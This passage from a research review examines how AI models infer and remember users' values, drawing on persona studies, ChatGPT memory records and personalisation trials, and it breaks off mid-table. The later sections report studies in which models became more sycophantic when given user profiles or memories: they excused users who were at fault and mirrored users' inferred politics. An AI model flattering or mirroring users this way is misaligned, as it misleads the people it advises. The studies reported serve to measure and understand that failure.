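Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered five questions as the participant, using four different personas:

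- The chat persona had a summary of the conversations, including insights about the person and shared memories.
- The survey persona had only the person's scores on the 19 Schwartz values.
- The opposite persona reversed the views attributed to the chat persona.
- The random persona had made-up value scores.

Two of the questions were the same for everyone, one about wealth and what the rich owe society and one about whether community bonds or individual freedom matter more. The other three were the participant's own. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing which persona had produced it. The table gives the average ratings.

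| Persona | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Survey | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Both personas with real information about the participant scored about a point higher than the random one. The random persona scored near the middle of the scale, partly because its answers were pleasant and vague enough to fit almost anyone. The difference between the chat and survey personas is too small to mean much, because with 20 people, each average in the first two columns could easily be off by half a point. Yun and colleagues present their figures as descriptive only.

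The survey persona came surprisingly close on the participants' own questions, given that many were about hobbies or plans, which value scores don't cover.

### Logic, detail and tone

Several participants recognised their own reasoning in the survey persona's answers and were surprised that 19 numbers could produce it. Others found these answers generic, or too firm on matters they wavered on. The chat persona added details from participants' lives. One participant said that an answer felt personal because it mentioned national parks and a fear of heights.

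In the job offer example, a survey persona might say that close relationships matter more than a higher salary. A chat persona might say "uh, yeah, I'd stay" and mention Sunday lunches with the partner's parents. Both answers express the same priority, but the user would probably rate the second higher.

The study's rating combined what an answer said with how it said it, so tone alone could account for the chat persona's small lead. The chat persona's instructions were to use the person's way of communicating, while the survey persona had none of the person's writing to draw on. Yun and colleagues chose a combined rating deliberately, because people in their pilot tests judged content and style at once. They then relied on participants' explanations to separate the two. Style came up most often in those explanations, with 30 comments.

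One participant wrote a question about their Myers-Briggs personality type. The chat persona got one letter wrong but still scored a 6. The participant thought the mistake was fair, because Day knew them only from a chatroom and could not have seen that they were extroverted.

The opposite persona may also have scored lower because of its style. In one printed example, it defends individual liberty in stiff, formal language ("I would posit"), while the other three personas write conversationally. At least one participant said they recognised it by its content, but another could have rejected the answer for its wording.

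For an assistant, matching a person's voice but getting their priorities wrong is worse than the reverse, because the familiar voice can make the mistake harder to notice. A fairer comparison would separate style from values, as the Deep Value Benchmark did. Researchers could rewrite the survey persona's answers in the participant's style and the chat persona's answers in neutral prose. If the ratings followed the style, they would be weak evidence about values.

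### Reading a value profile out of small talk

Yun and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro fill in the 57-item questionnaire for each participant, using only the chats. They then showed each participant two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart from their own answers represented them better.

The model gave exactly the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random on a six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it sounds. Weighted kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The table shows five of the 19 values.

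| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Power over resources (wealth) | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Self-direction in thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

On independent thinking (the last row), the model's answers were usually close to the right one but hardly distinguished participants who valued it more from those who valued it less. Closeness can mislead in this way when nearly everyone rates a value highly. Across all 19 values, kappa averages about 0.25.

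Some errors came from treating silence as evidence of indifference. One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2 on the grounds that he didn't think about it, but the subject had never come up. Suppose that 95% of people who care about their country's stability would not mention it in a month of chatting with a friend, compared with 99% of those who don't care. If a person were equally likely to care or not, their silence would raise the chance that they don't care only from 50% to 51%.

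*Value Faces* (2026) also had a model rate Schwartz values from conversations, but let it answer "no data" because, in pilot tests without that option, models gave low ratings to values that nobody had discussed. Yun and colleagues' prompt asked for a score and a confidence level on every item.

Other errors came from reading too much into small details. The model inferred that one participant cared little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. In another case, it sensibly inferred a moderate concern for national stability from a participant's strategy games, reading about AI risk and plans for law school, and its score matched his own.

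Conversation is a better source when somebody asks about the right things. An interviewer can raise subjects that may never come up in small talk. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes an experiment by Park and colleagues, who built simulations of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Simulations based on demographics alone reached about 70%. These scores measure how well the simulations matched recorded answers, not whether they convinced the people they described.

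### How far to trust the person's own verdict

The questionnaire is an imperfect standard too. One of Yun and colleagues' participants found that she had misread some items. A Korean participant thought that people from her country tend to choose the middle of a scale. A third had rated caring for nature highly but accepted the model's low score as fair because she did little about it, so that score may describe her behaviour better than her values.

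People also change their answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same answer on 80% of items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and on 58% of personality items, so no model could be expected to match their answers all the time. Simulations of the same people, based on interviews and run twice on Claude Opus 5.5, gave the same answers both times on 96% and 92% of the items, respectively, so a profile can be stable without being accurate.

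Outside readers would not settle the comparison either, because the values a text expresses seem to depend partly on who is reading it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people which values they saw in social media posts, and found that they agreed little with one another or with language models. A system that learned from a few of a person's own ratings predicted that person's readings better than other people's readings did.

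A persuasive explanation can also change how people judge a profile. Yun and colleagues let participants read the model's reasoning for each item after the blind comparison. The man with the score of 2 for national security read that he did not think about the subject, and agreed. He may have learned something about himself or been swayed by a fluent argument. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. This is weak evidence that the profiles were right, because many of them had just read confident explanations of their own personalities.

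### Five days of relationship advice

People may recognise themselves in a profile without benefiting from it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) used a randomised trial at Google DeepMind to test how personalisation affects users. They analysed data from 992 people who talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included setting boundaries, forgiving someone and planning a difficult conversation.

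Every participant first completed a long survey about their background, personality, recent life events, hobbies, politics and values, including a short Schwartz scale. Akbulut and colleagues then randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the model. The control version had no information about the user, the survey version had a plain-English summary of the user's answers, and the memory version had a summary of the user's earlier sessions, updated after each day.

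The table compares each personalised version with the control using Cohen's d, which here is the difference between them divided by the variation that the statistical model left unexplained. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. Akbulut and colleagues corrected for the number of tests only for the outcomes they had registered in advance, so a few of the other outcomes could have reached significance by chance.

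| Outcome | Status | Survey | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model felt personalised | Check on the design | 0.79* | 0.67* |
| Closeness to the model, average | Planned | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | Planned | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Self-reported disclosure, overall | Planned | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Regret about sharing information | Planned | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Would act on the advice, first session | Exploratory | −0.41* | −0.35* |
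| Plausible suggestions accepted | Exploratory | 0.10 | 0.17* |
| Acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | Exploratory | −0.16* | −0.23* |

Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, unlike those in PRISM-X. This is probably because these models had facts about people's lives, while the fine-tuned model in PRISM-X had learned only from ratings.

Noticing the personalisation did not make people feel closer to the model. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day on a seven-point scale, at a similar rate in all three groups. Participants also found the model more competent and more useful as the days passed, whether or not it had any information about them. A company that tested only a personalised assistant could easily mistake an effect of familiarity for an effect of personalisation.

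After the last conversation, participants took a test of over-reliance. They listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and earned a bonus for each one that was physically possible. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from an assistant, half of them meant to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. Neither personalised group copied more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group did copy more of the plausible ones, which is reasonable if they thought the suggestions were good.

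Everyone saw the same suggestions and none concerned the user, so the test measures only whether trust carries over to an unrelated task. (One of the "impossible" uses was as a compass needle, which a magnetised steel paperclip can serve as.) The test does not show whether people accept bad advice about their own relationships more readily when it fits what they have told the model. The trial also did not measure whether the personalised models agreed with users more, an effect that MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports for long conversations.

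### A memory effect with no memory

After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to act on the model's advice than people in the control group. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.39 points for the survey group and 0.34 for the memory group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a model that seems to know them before they have built any rapport with it.

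This could explain the result for the survey version but not for the memory version. On the first day, the memory was empty because there were no earlier sessions to summarise, so the model had no more information about the user than the control model had. But their instructions differed. The control model was instructed to give helpful and specific responses, while both personalised prompts added long guidance on tailoring, including that the user's personal context was available and that very few responses should be generic. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may explain the difference in results.

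It is unclear which part of the guidance mattered. A model told to personalise but given nothing to draw on might read too much into the little the user has just said. The personalised prompts, as printed, also include instructions to match the user's emotional intensity and avoid catastrophising, which the printed control prompt lacks. However, Akbulut and colleagues say they changed the instructions in all three versions to prevent emotional escalation. If the extra instructions made the advice calmer, it may have seemed less worth acting on.

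The survey version had the same guidance, so the wording may also have contributed to its lower score. The survey and memory prompts were nearly identical, so comparing them with each other is safer than comparing either with the control. A better control would have used the full personalised prompt with an empty profile, or with a stranger's profile, as in the VISTA experiments.

Willingness to act on the advice rose in all groups over the five days. It rose faster in the survey group, which nearly caught up, but the difference in rate was barely significant (p = 0.046) in an uncorrected analysis.

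### What people disclosed, and whom they would ask next

The three groups reported equally deep and intimate conversations. Akbulut and colleagues also used Gemini to count the separate feelings, opinions, experiences and facts people revealed in their messages. This exploratory count rose in every group, and faster with the memory version. The average was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 in the control group, a difference that just missed significance after correction (p = 0.052). The extra disclosures were mostly opinions and personal experiences.

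If memory really does lead people to tell the model more, the effect could build on itself, because the model then has more to remember. People may not notice that they are sharing more, since they did not describe their conversations as any more intimate. But a favourite film and a family secret each count as one disclosure, so people could have shared more without sharing anything more sensitive.

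Akbulut and colleagues had planned to measure comfort with human advisers, but they changed the statistical model they had registered for it. After five days, all three groups were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an expert or an acquaintance. Comfort with all three kinds of human adviser fell in the control and memory groups, while comfort with friends and experts stayed about level in the survey group. Relative to comfort with the chatbot, the survey group's comfort with experts ended significantly higher than the control group's, by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. The difference for friends was 0.25 points and not significant.

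Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a file of survey answers feels like a machine, while one that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more like a friend and so competes with real friends. This is plausible but untested. The memory group did not feel closer to the model than the survey group did, although they might be expected to if this explanation were right. Every group also used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show that chatbots caused the fall in comfort. Showing that would require a comparison group who spent the same five days thinking about their relationships without using a chatbot.

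### Stated facts, not inferred values

Akbulut and colleagues told the models to use the information they had and not to speculate further about the user, which is the most important limit on what their study can show about unstated values. The survey summaries restated people's answers, and the memory summaries recorded what people had said. The first day's topic asked participants which values they cared about most in close relationships, so the memory version could begin its second session with a list of those values in the user's own words.

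The trial therefore provides little evidence of how people would react to a model that inferred their values. Such a model would sometimes be wrong, like the one that took a cheap kebab as a sign of indifference to wealth. If users notice a mistake like that, they may trust the next piece of advice less. Otherwise, they may follow advice meant for someone with other priorities.

Akbulut and colleagues also did not measure whether the advice gave weight to the values in people's profiles. A model could have earned its high score for personalisation by mentioning a user's dog and night shifts while giving everyone the same view of when to forgive a friend. A trial could test inferred values by giving one group profiles that a model had estimated from their chats, and another group the same kind of profiles after they had corrected them.

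## ChatGPT's memory: what an assistant records about its users

In Google DeepMind's trial of relationship advice, the notes about each user covered five days and one subject. Commercial assistants keep similar notes, called memory, for as long as the user leaves the feature on, and the assistant chooses most of what they contain. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from real ChatGPT users, most of whom had not asked ChatGPT to remember anything.

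### How a conversation becomes a profile

The version of ChatGPT that they studied built up its memory in four steps:

1. The user sends a message.
2. The model judges whether the message contains something useful for later conversations. If so, it writes a short sentence and passes it to a tool called "bio".
3. The tool adds the sentence to a list, and the app shows the notice "Updated saved memory".
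4. ChatGPT takes the list into account in all later responses, unless the user deletes an entry.

One user wrote "I prefer work life balance", and ChatGPT stored "User prefers work-life balance". If this user later asks about a better-paid job in another city, the entry will probably make ChatGPT less likely to recommend it, even if the user was only complaining about one employer.

Custom instructions also shape later responses, but the user writes them. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes them as direct guidance from the user, whereas memory uses information that develops across conversations. Custom instructions can be inaccurate if users describe themselves badly or forget to update the text. A memory entry can also be wrong because the model misinterpreted a conversation.

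The difference is smaller when users ask an assistant to remember a fact. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests saving "Always give me vegetarian recipes" or "Remember that I don't own a car". The model can follow the first as an instruction, but with the second it has to guess whether the user can't afford a car, dislikes driving or worries about emissions, and each reason would call for different travel advice.

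### What users can see and change

ChatGPT's memory has changed since Dash and colleagues' participants used it. OpenAI now offers an "improved memory" that continually updates a broad summary instead of adding to a list, though some users can switch back to the list. The model also looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response, rather than considering every entry for every response.

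Claude used to summarise conversations once a day, but it now saves individual topics as separate entries during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The new memory also works in Cowork, a version of Claude for longer office tasks. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) dates that extension to 25 August 2026.

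| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What memory can draw on | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail | Chats and Cowork tasks | Saved information, past chats, other Google apps the user connects |
| What the user can see | A summary, and sometimes a list of sources below a response | Every saved topic, and links to past chats that a response cites | Saved information, and sometimes an explanation of what a response used |
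| How to correct it | Edit the summary or a saved memory, or tell ChatGPT | Edit or delete a topic, or tell Claude | Edit or delete saved information |
| How to stop it | Turn memory off, or use a temporary chat without personalisation | Pause or reset memory, or use an incognito chat | Turn off saved information or past chats |

Some of these features vary by plan and country. Memory is on by default for Claude's personal plans, and Google's setting for using past chats was on by default at launch. Many people therefore have a profile because they never turned the feature off.

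OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details the model can still use, and that the sources listed below a response may not include everything that influenced it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. In both ChatGPT and Claude, memories can outlast the chats they came from, so deleting a conversation may not delete what the model concluded from it.

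OpenAI and Anthropic treat sensitive subjects differently. By default, Anthropic keeps health, ethnicity, religious beliefs and politics out of Claude's memory. Users who opt in get a notice whenever Claude saves something on these subjects, but Claude never stores some details, such as immigration status. OpenAI says that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it.

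Religion and politics are also subjects on which people's values matter a great deal. Under Claude's default, someone who wants advice that fits their faith must choose between opting in and explaining their faith again in each conversation.

### 2,050 entries from 65 people

European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers built a website where people could donate ChatGPT histories obtained this way. The researchers did not collect the separate file with each user's name, email address and phone number.

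Dash and colleagues analysed the histories of 80 donors, each with at least 100 conversations. About a third were in the United States and most of the others were in Europe. Sixty-five of the donors had memory entries, averaging about 32 each. The table gives the four main results.

| Result | Share | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Entries ChatGPT created without a request | 96% | A search of the user's message for words such as "remember" and "save" |
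| Entries with psychological information | 52% | Labels from GPT-4o, which then checked its own labels |
| Entries with personal data | 28% | Labels from GPT-4o, based on definitions in European law |
| Grounding in the user's context | 84% | Average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's messages or earlier entries |

Only 84 entries followed a request to remember or forget something, and all of these requests came from 25 people. OpenAI's help page *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* still describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", which fits about 4% of the entries. The 96% figure for entries saved without a request may be slightly too high. The search words that Dash and colleagues list for finding requests are all English, but 30 of the 65 people mainly wrote in other languages, so the search might have missed a request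 in Italian, for example.

The psychological entries mention a mental state, such as an emotion, a belief or a desire. Two researchers labelled a sample, and GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 93% of the time on average. Desires, which include any preference or goal, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. Values counted as beliefs, which appeared in only 11% of the psychological entries, or less than 6% of all entries. Some desires also express a value, as the remark about work-life balance may, but ChatGPT mostly recorded what people wanted without recording their reasons.

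Some entries were much more intimate than preferences. One recorded a user's fear of failure, "particularly related to making major career decisions". A model could use this when the user asks about a job offer, but it is unclear how, because the user might want reassurance that staying is sensible or help taking the risk.

GPT-4o's labels for personal data were less reliable, matching the researchers' labels 74% of the time. They also followed a narrower definition than European law, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. The instructions to GPT-4o, for example, classed a language preference as non-personal. Since ChatGPT stores every entry under somebody's account, the 28% is better understood as the share containing details such as a name or an occupation.

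Seven percent of entries contained data that the law protects more strictly than other personal data, most often about health. More than half of the participants had at least one such entry. OpenAI had said it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details unprompted, but the training evidently did not always work.

### How closely the entries followed the conversations

The 84% does not mean that 84% of the entries were true, because all of an entry's words can appear in a user's history without the history supporting the entry. For example, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". Only one of the entry's three words appears in the request, so the overlap with that message is 33%. If an earlier entry were "User likes hiking", the user's full history would contain all three words and the overlap would rise to 100%, even though the earlier entry is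 unrelated to Nirvana.

Across the dataset, each entry overlapped on average 47% with the message that triggered it and 63% with the user's messages in the same conversation. The average reached 84% only when Dash and colleagues added the full history and earlier entries. Some of that increase must come from real information in earlier messages, and some from common words and the standard phrasing of entries.

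The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's messages and earlier entries, which is a better test. It rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Its ratings closely matched the researchers' on a sample of 50. Some "unsupported" entries probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given, such as a CV containing the user's name.

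GPT-4o rated the Nirvana entry as weakly supported. Most people who ask for similar bands presumably like Nirvana, but someone choosing music for a friend's party may not. At these rates, a user with 32 entries would have about three weakly supported or unsupported ones. Dash and colleagues reasonably conclude that most entries represent the conversations faithfully.

However, they did not ask participants whether the entries were true of them. An entry can match a message but be out of date, or record a passing mood as a lasting trait. These results also don't show how accurate ChatGPT's newer memory is, because it combines more sources into a summary. With the older list, users could at least see and delete each claim separately.

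### From a name to a value

Sixty-three percent of participants had a name in ChatGPT's memory. A name can suggest someone's sex, ethnicity or religion, and a dialect or hobby can suggest their age or class. A model may then attribute to the user the values it associates with people with those traits. PersonaMem-v2 found that models were less accurate about preferences that went against a stereotype.

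Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested what models infer about a user who mentions things stereotypically associated with a demographic group. They created conversations containing such cues, asked the model questions about the user, and examined its internal activations for signs of what it had inferred. The models inferred demographic traits from the cues, and for some groups they still did so when the user said that they belonged to a different group. The researchers reduced the effect by steering the activations towards the user's stated identity, but an ordinary user can't do this.

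Memory can make such a guess seem more certain than it was. Suppose that a user's name suggests, with a probability of 70%, that they are religious. In this invented population, 60% of religious people and 30% of others put tradition first. The probability that the user does so is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51

which is close to even. If the assistant stores "User is religious", a later conversation will treat the first guess as a fact and start from 60%. If it stores "User values tradition", the later conversation may start from near certainty, although the only evidence is still a name.

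An assistant could avoid recording inferences as facts by storing the evidence along with how uncertain the conclusion is. "Asked for bands like Nirvana in March" is a safer entry than "likes Nirvana". However, this would mean keeping more of what people wrote, which is worse for their privacy.

Some inferences from group cues are harmless. If a user writes "colour" and asks about football rules, a model can reasonably assume that they mean soccer. It would be much worse to give a simpler answer to someone who writes in a dialect that the model associates with less education. The football fan can correct a wrong guess in one sentence, but the dialect speaker may never know that a better answer was available. Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, propose judging such cases individually, using principles from three schools of moral philosophy, rather than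 allowing or banning all of them.

### Consent and the right to object

The case for inferring values is strongest for people who can't easily say what they value. They would otherwise have to fill in questionnaires, write instructions or explain themselves again in each conversation. An assistant that has helped someone turn down three promotions may infer a priority they have never put into words, and can mention it when a fourth offer arrives.

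The case against inferring users' values is that people have not agreed to these guesses and may not be able to contest them. A user can tell at once whether "User lives in Lyon" is right, but may be unsure about "User values security", which makes it harder to dispute. If the model infers values afresh in each conversation, there may be no entry to correct. Participants in PRISM-X also found such inference less acceptable, on average, than learning from their ratings.

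Leaving sensitive subjects out of memory helps only partly. A note that someone prefers halal restaurants is about food, but it also suggests their religion. Even if the note is accurate and useful, the user has nowhere to check the guess it leads to.

Dash and colleagues developed a tool, Attribution Shield, that warns users when a message reveals something sensitive and suggests a less personal version. For example, it would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, two of the researchers judged that the rewording preserved the usefulness of the response in about 90% of cases. This works for general information, but in the job example, removing the partner from the question would also remove information the advice should depend on.

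*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting users personalise a model within restrictions set by society and by the organisation that provides it. It discusses several risks, including profiling, in which a system sorts people into categories without their consent. The framework limits the changes users may request, but users also need protection from changes they didn't request. Claude's separate opt-in for sensitive memories offers a modest form of this protection.

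### What developers tell their models about unstated intentions

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform this understanding.

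The new Spec also limits how far a model may act on its guesses about what a user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model undermines human agency when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In the Spec's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

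Newsroom America reports another rule, under which users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Memory could make this rule harder to follow, since a stored profile can make a model more agreeable.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, takes a similar position on unstated intentions. It tells Claude to consider the goals behind a request and the standards a response should meet, even when the user doesn't mention them. It also tells Claude not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Mowshowitz sees a wider contrast between the documents, with OpenAI relying more on rules and Anthropic more on character and virtue.

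Neither document settles how openly an assistant should use what it remembers. Mowshowitz summarises the Spec's advice as using context without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request, and working it in "silently or naturally" where possible. This makes sense for a vegetarian who wants a recipe and doesn't need a reminder of their diet. It is riskier for the user with the entry about work-life balance. If the model recommends turning down the job partly because of that entry but doesn't say so, the user may take the recommendation for neutral advice. If it mentions the entry and asks whether it still applies, the user can say that it was only about their last employer.

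## Inferred views and agreement: the MIT and Penn State study

A model can use what it knows about a user to give relevant advice, but also to tell the user what they want to hear. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how often information about real users makes models do the latter. They had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini instead of their usual one for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on subjects from household budgets to statistics. The researchers then put new questions to several models, with and without each student's history.

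The researchers measured two kinds of sycophancy. *Agreement sycophancy* is excessive agreement or flattery, such as assuring someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. *Perspective sycophancy* is excessive mirroring of the user's outlook. A model might explain tax policy to a conservative user entirely from a conservative point of view, without saying that conservatives are right.

### Advice for people who were in the wrong

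For the agreement test, the researchers took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's readers had decided that all ten posters were at fault. In one post, a cancelled flight strands two friends for 17 hours, and the one with a visa goes to a free hotel while the other stays in a noisy airport. Five models answered shortened versions of the posts. A response counted as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the responses, and on a sample its judgments matched the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

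Each model answered with no context, with unrelated synthetic conversations, with a student's real conversations, or with a memory profile. The profile was a summary of the student's personality, up to 20 sentences long, that a model had written from those conversations. The table shows how often advice was sycophantic without context, and how many percentage points each kind of context added. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

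| Model | No context | Unrelated text | Real conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1 | +2 | +33* |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5* | +4* | +16* |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9* | +5 | +3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9* | +12* | +45* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15* | +25* | −6 |

Jain and colleagues report the largest change as "+45%", meaning 45 percentage points. Gemini's rate of sycophantic advice rose from 30% to about 75%, making it two and a half times as high.

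Memory profiles had the largest effect on three of the five models, although they contained much less information than the conversations they came from. This may be because the prompt used with the profiles told the model to respond based on the user's personality traits, while the full conversations came with no such instruction. As in Google DeepMind's trial of relationship advice, the design does not separate the effect of the information from the effect of the instruction to use it.

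Unrelated text contained nothing about the student, yet it made three models more agreeable. Part of the effect of a long conversation may therefore come from its length. (The Llama figures are the least reliable, because the researchers had to discard 38% of the real conversations and 55% of the synthetic ones, after which the model wrote gibberish.)

The baseline rates are harder to interpret than the changes. In one scenario, the user gets home from work at 5:30 and wants a friend's guests to leave before 7. Without the details of the original post, "you're not wrong" is a defensible answer. But the missing details do not explain why a profile made three models less likely to find fault with the user, because the question was the same in every condition.

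### Mirroring depends on a correct guess

To test mirroring, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as abortion, taxes and immigration. Students saw two explanations for each subject, one written with their conversations in context and one without. They rated how closely each matched their own political views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar). Each model also guessed the student's politics, and the student rated how accurate the guess was.

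Without context, the baseline rating was 2.64 for Claude and 3.22 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding the conversations did not by itself make a significant difference. But when the model guessed the student's politics very accurately, ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.25 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini than when it could not make a guess.

Few of the conversations were about politics, so the models had little evidence of the students' political views. Even so, Claude inferred the views of 45% of the students at least roughly correctly, and GPT 4.1 Mini those of 71%. One student had mainly discussed statistics and work emails. One model inferred a pragmatic, centrist outlook from the student's care with data, while the other replied that it had no basis for a guess.

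This result complicates research on inferring values, because better inference can make mirroring worse. A model cannot mirror views it has not inferred, which gives the user some accidental protection against an echo chamber. A method that infers political views from small clues would remove that protection unless something else limited how the model used those views.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from 38 students and two models from 2025, and students whose politics were easy to guess may have differed from the others in other ways. How well Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini inferred a student's personality also made no significant difference to how often they failed to find fault.

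### Notes that leave out the correction

The researchers created the students' memory profiles themselves because they could not test the memory of commercial chatbots directly. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three note-taking memory systems that developers can add to an assistant: Mem0, MemOS and Zep.

The test used 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas on which most people agree. For each, language models generated an earlier conversation in which a simulated user expressed a misconception, or a norm that would favour the immoral choice. The researchers measured how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no earlier conversation. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

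| What GPT-5.2 had | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On the moral dilemmas, notes about a conversation misled the model three to seven times as often as the conversation itself. The rate rose even more sharply for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

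Bensal and colleagues attribute most of this to omissions in the notes. A system that records only the user's side keeps the user's mistake without the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate was similar whether the assistant had supported the user's view on a moral question (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). Zep retains more of the assistant's side, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant had been critical. When the user had accepted the criticism, even Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

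A norm that a user has endorsed is close to a value, so in some of the dilemmas the model may have given the answer it thought this user would give. That would be a reasonable way to predict the user, but not to judge whether an action is wrong.

Memory also affected tasks with no right answer. According to the ICLR conference abstract of *Recalling Too Well*, creative responses matched irrelevant preferences from earlier conversations 87% to 91% of the time with a memory system, compared with 47% to 55% with the chat history.

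### What PRISK's percentages mean

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports some of the largest effects. In its benchmark, PRISK, 13 models received a user profile, retrieved memories, both or neither. The paper reports average "degradation" of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7% on three measures. These percentages are point differences between average scores on a 0-to-100 scale, where higher is better.

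| What the score measures | No user information | Profile and memories | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 100 | 54 | 45.9 |
| Including the options useful to this user | 81 | 40 | 41.7 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 25 | 61.7 |

The score for useful options is the percentage of those options that the response included. The other two scores are a judge model's ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, converted to percentages. A drop of 61.7 means the average rating for sycophancy got worse by about 2.5 points out of a possible 4, not that 61.7% of responses became sycophantic. The judge also rated how far a response had moved towards the user's preferences compared with a general one, so the score may penalise some reasonable tailoring.

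The benchmark shows that the content of a profile affects the answer. When the researchers reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of the responses they tested switched to the opposite side. The questions were factual, and a model could answer them without knowing anything about the user.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted a response as a failure only if it did not challenge a claim that needed correction, so models were not penalised for reasonable agreement. They labelled the claims in 3,298 simulated user messages in advance, for example as invalid or contested. The judge model that graded the responses also had separate labels for religious or value-based claims and for personal experiences that nobody else can check. Across 14 models, placing the user's profile directly before the message raised the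 failure rate by 6.97 percentage points. Conversations with a different person also raised it, while long analytical text on other subjects lowered it slightly. The profile's effect was smaller than in the MIT and Penn State study, probably in part because the definition of failure was stricter, although the models and questions also differed.

### Adviser or debating partner

Personalisation can also make a model more willing to challenge its user. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models randomly generated user personas without telling them how to use the information. A judge model compared each personalised response with one written without a persona. If the persona had no effect, the personalised response would score higher about 50% of the time.

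| Task | Quality compared | Personalised response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
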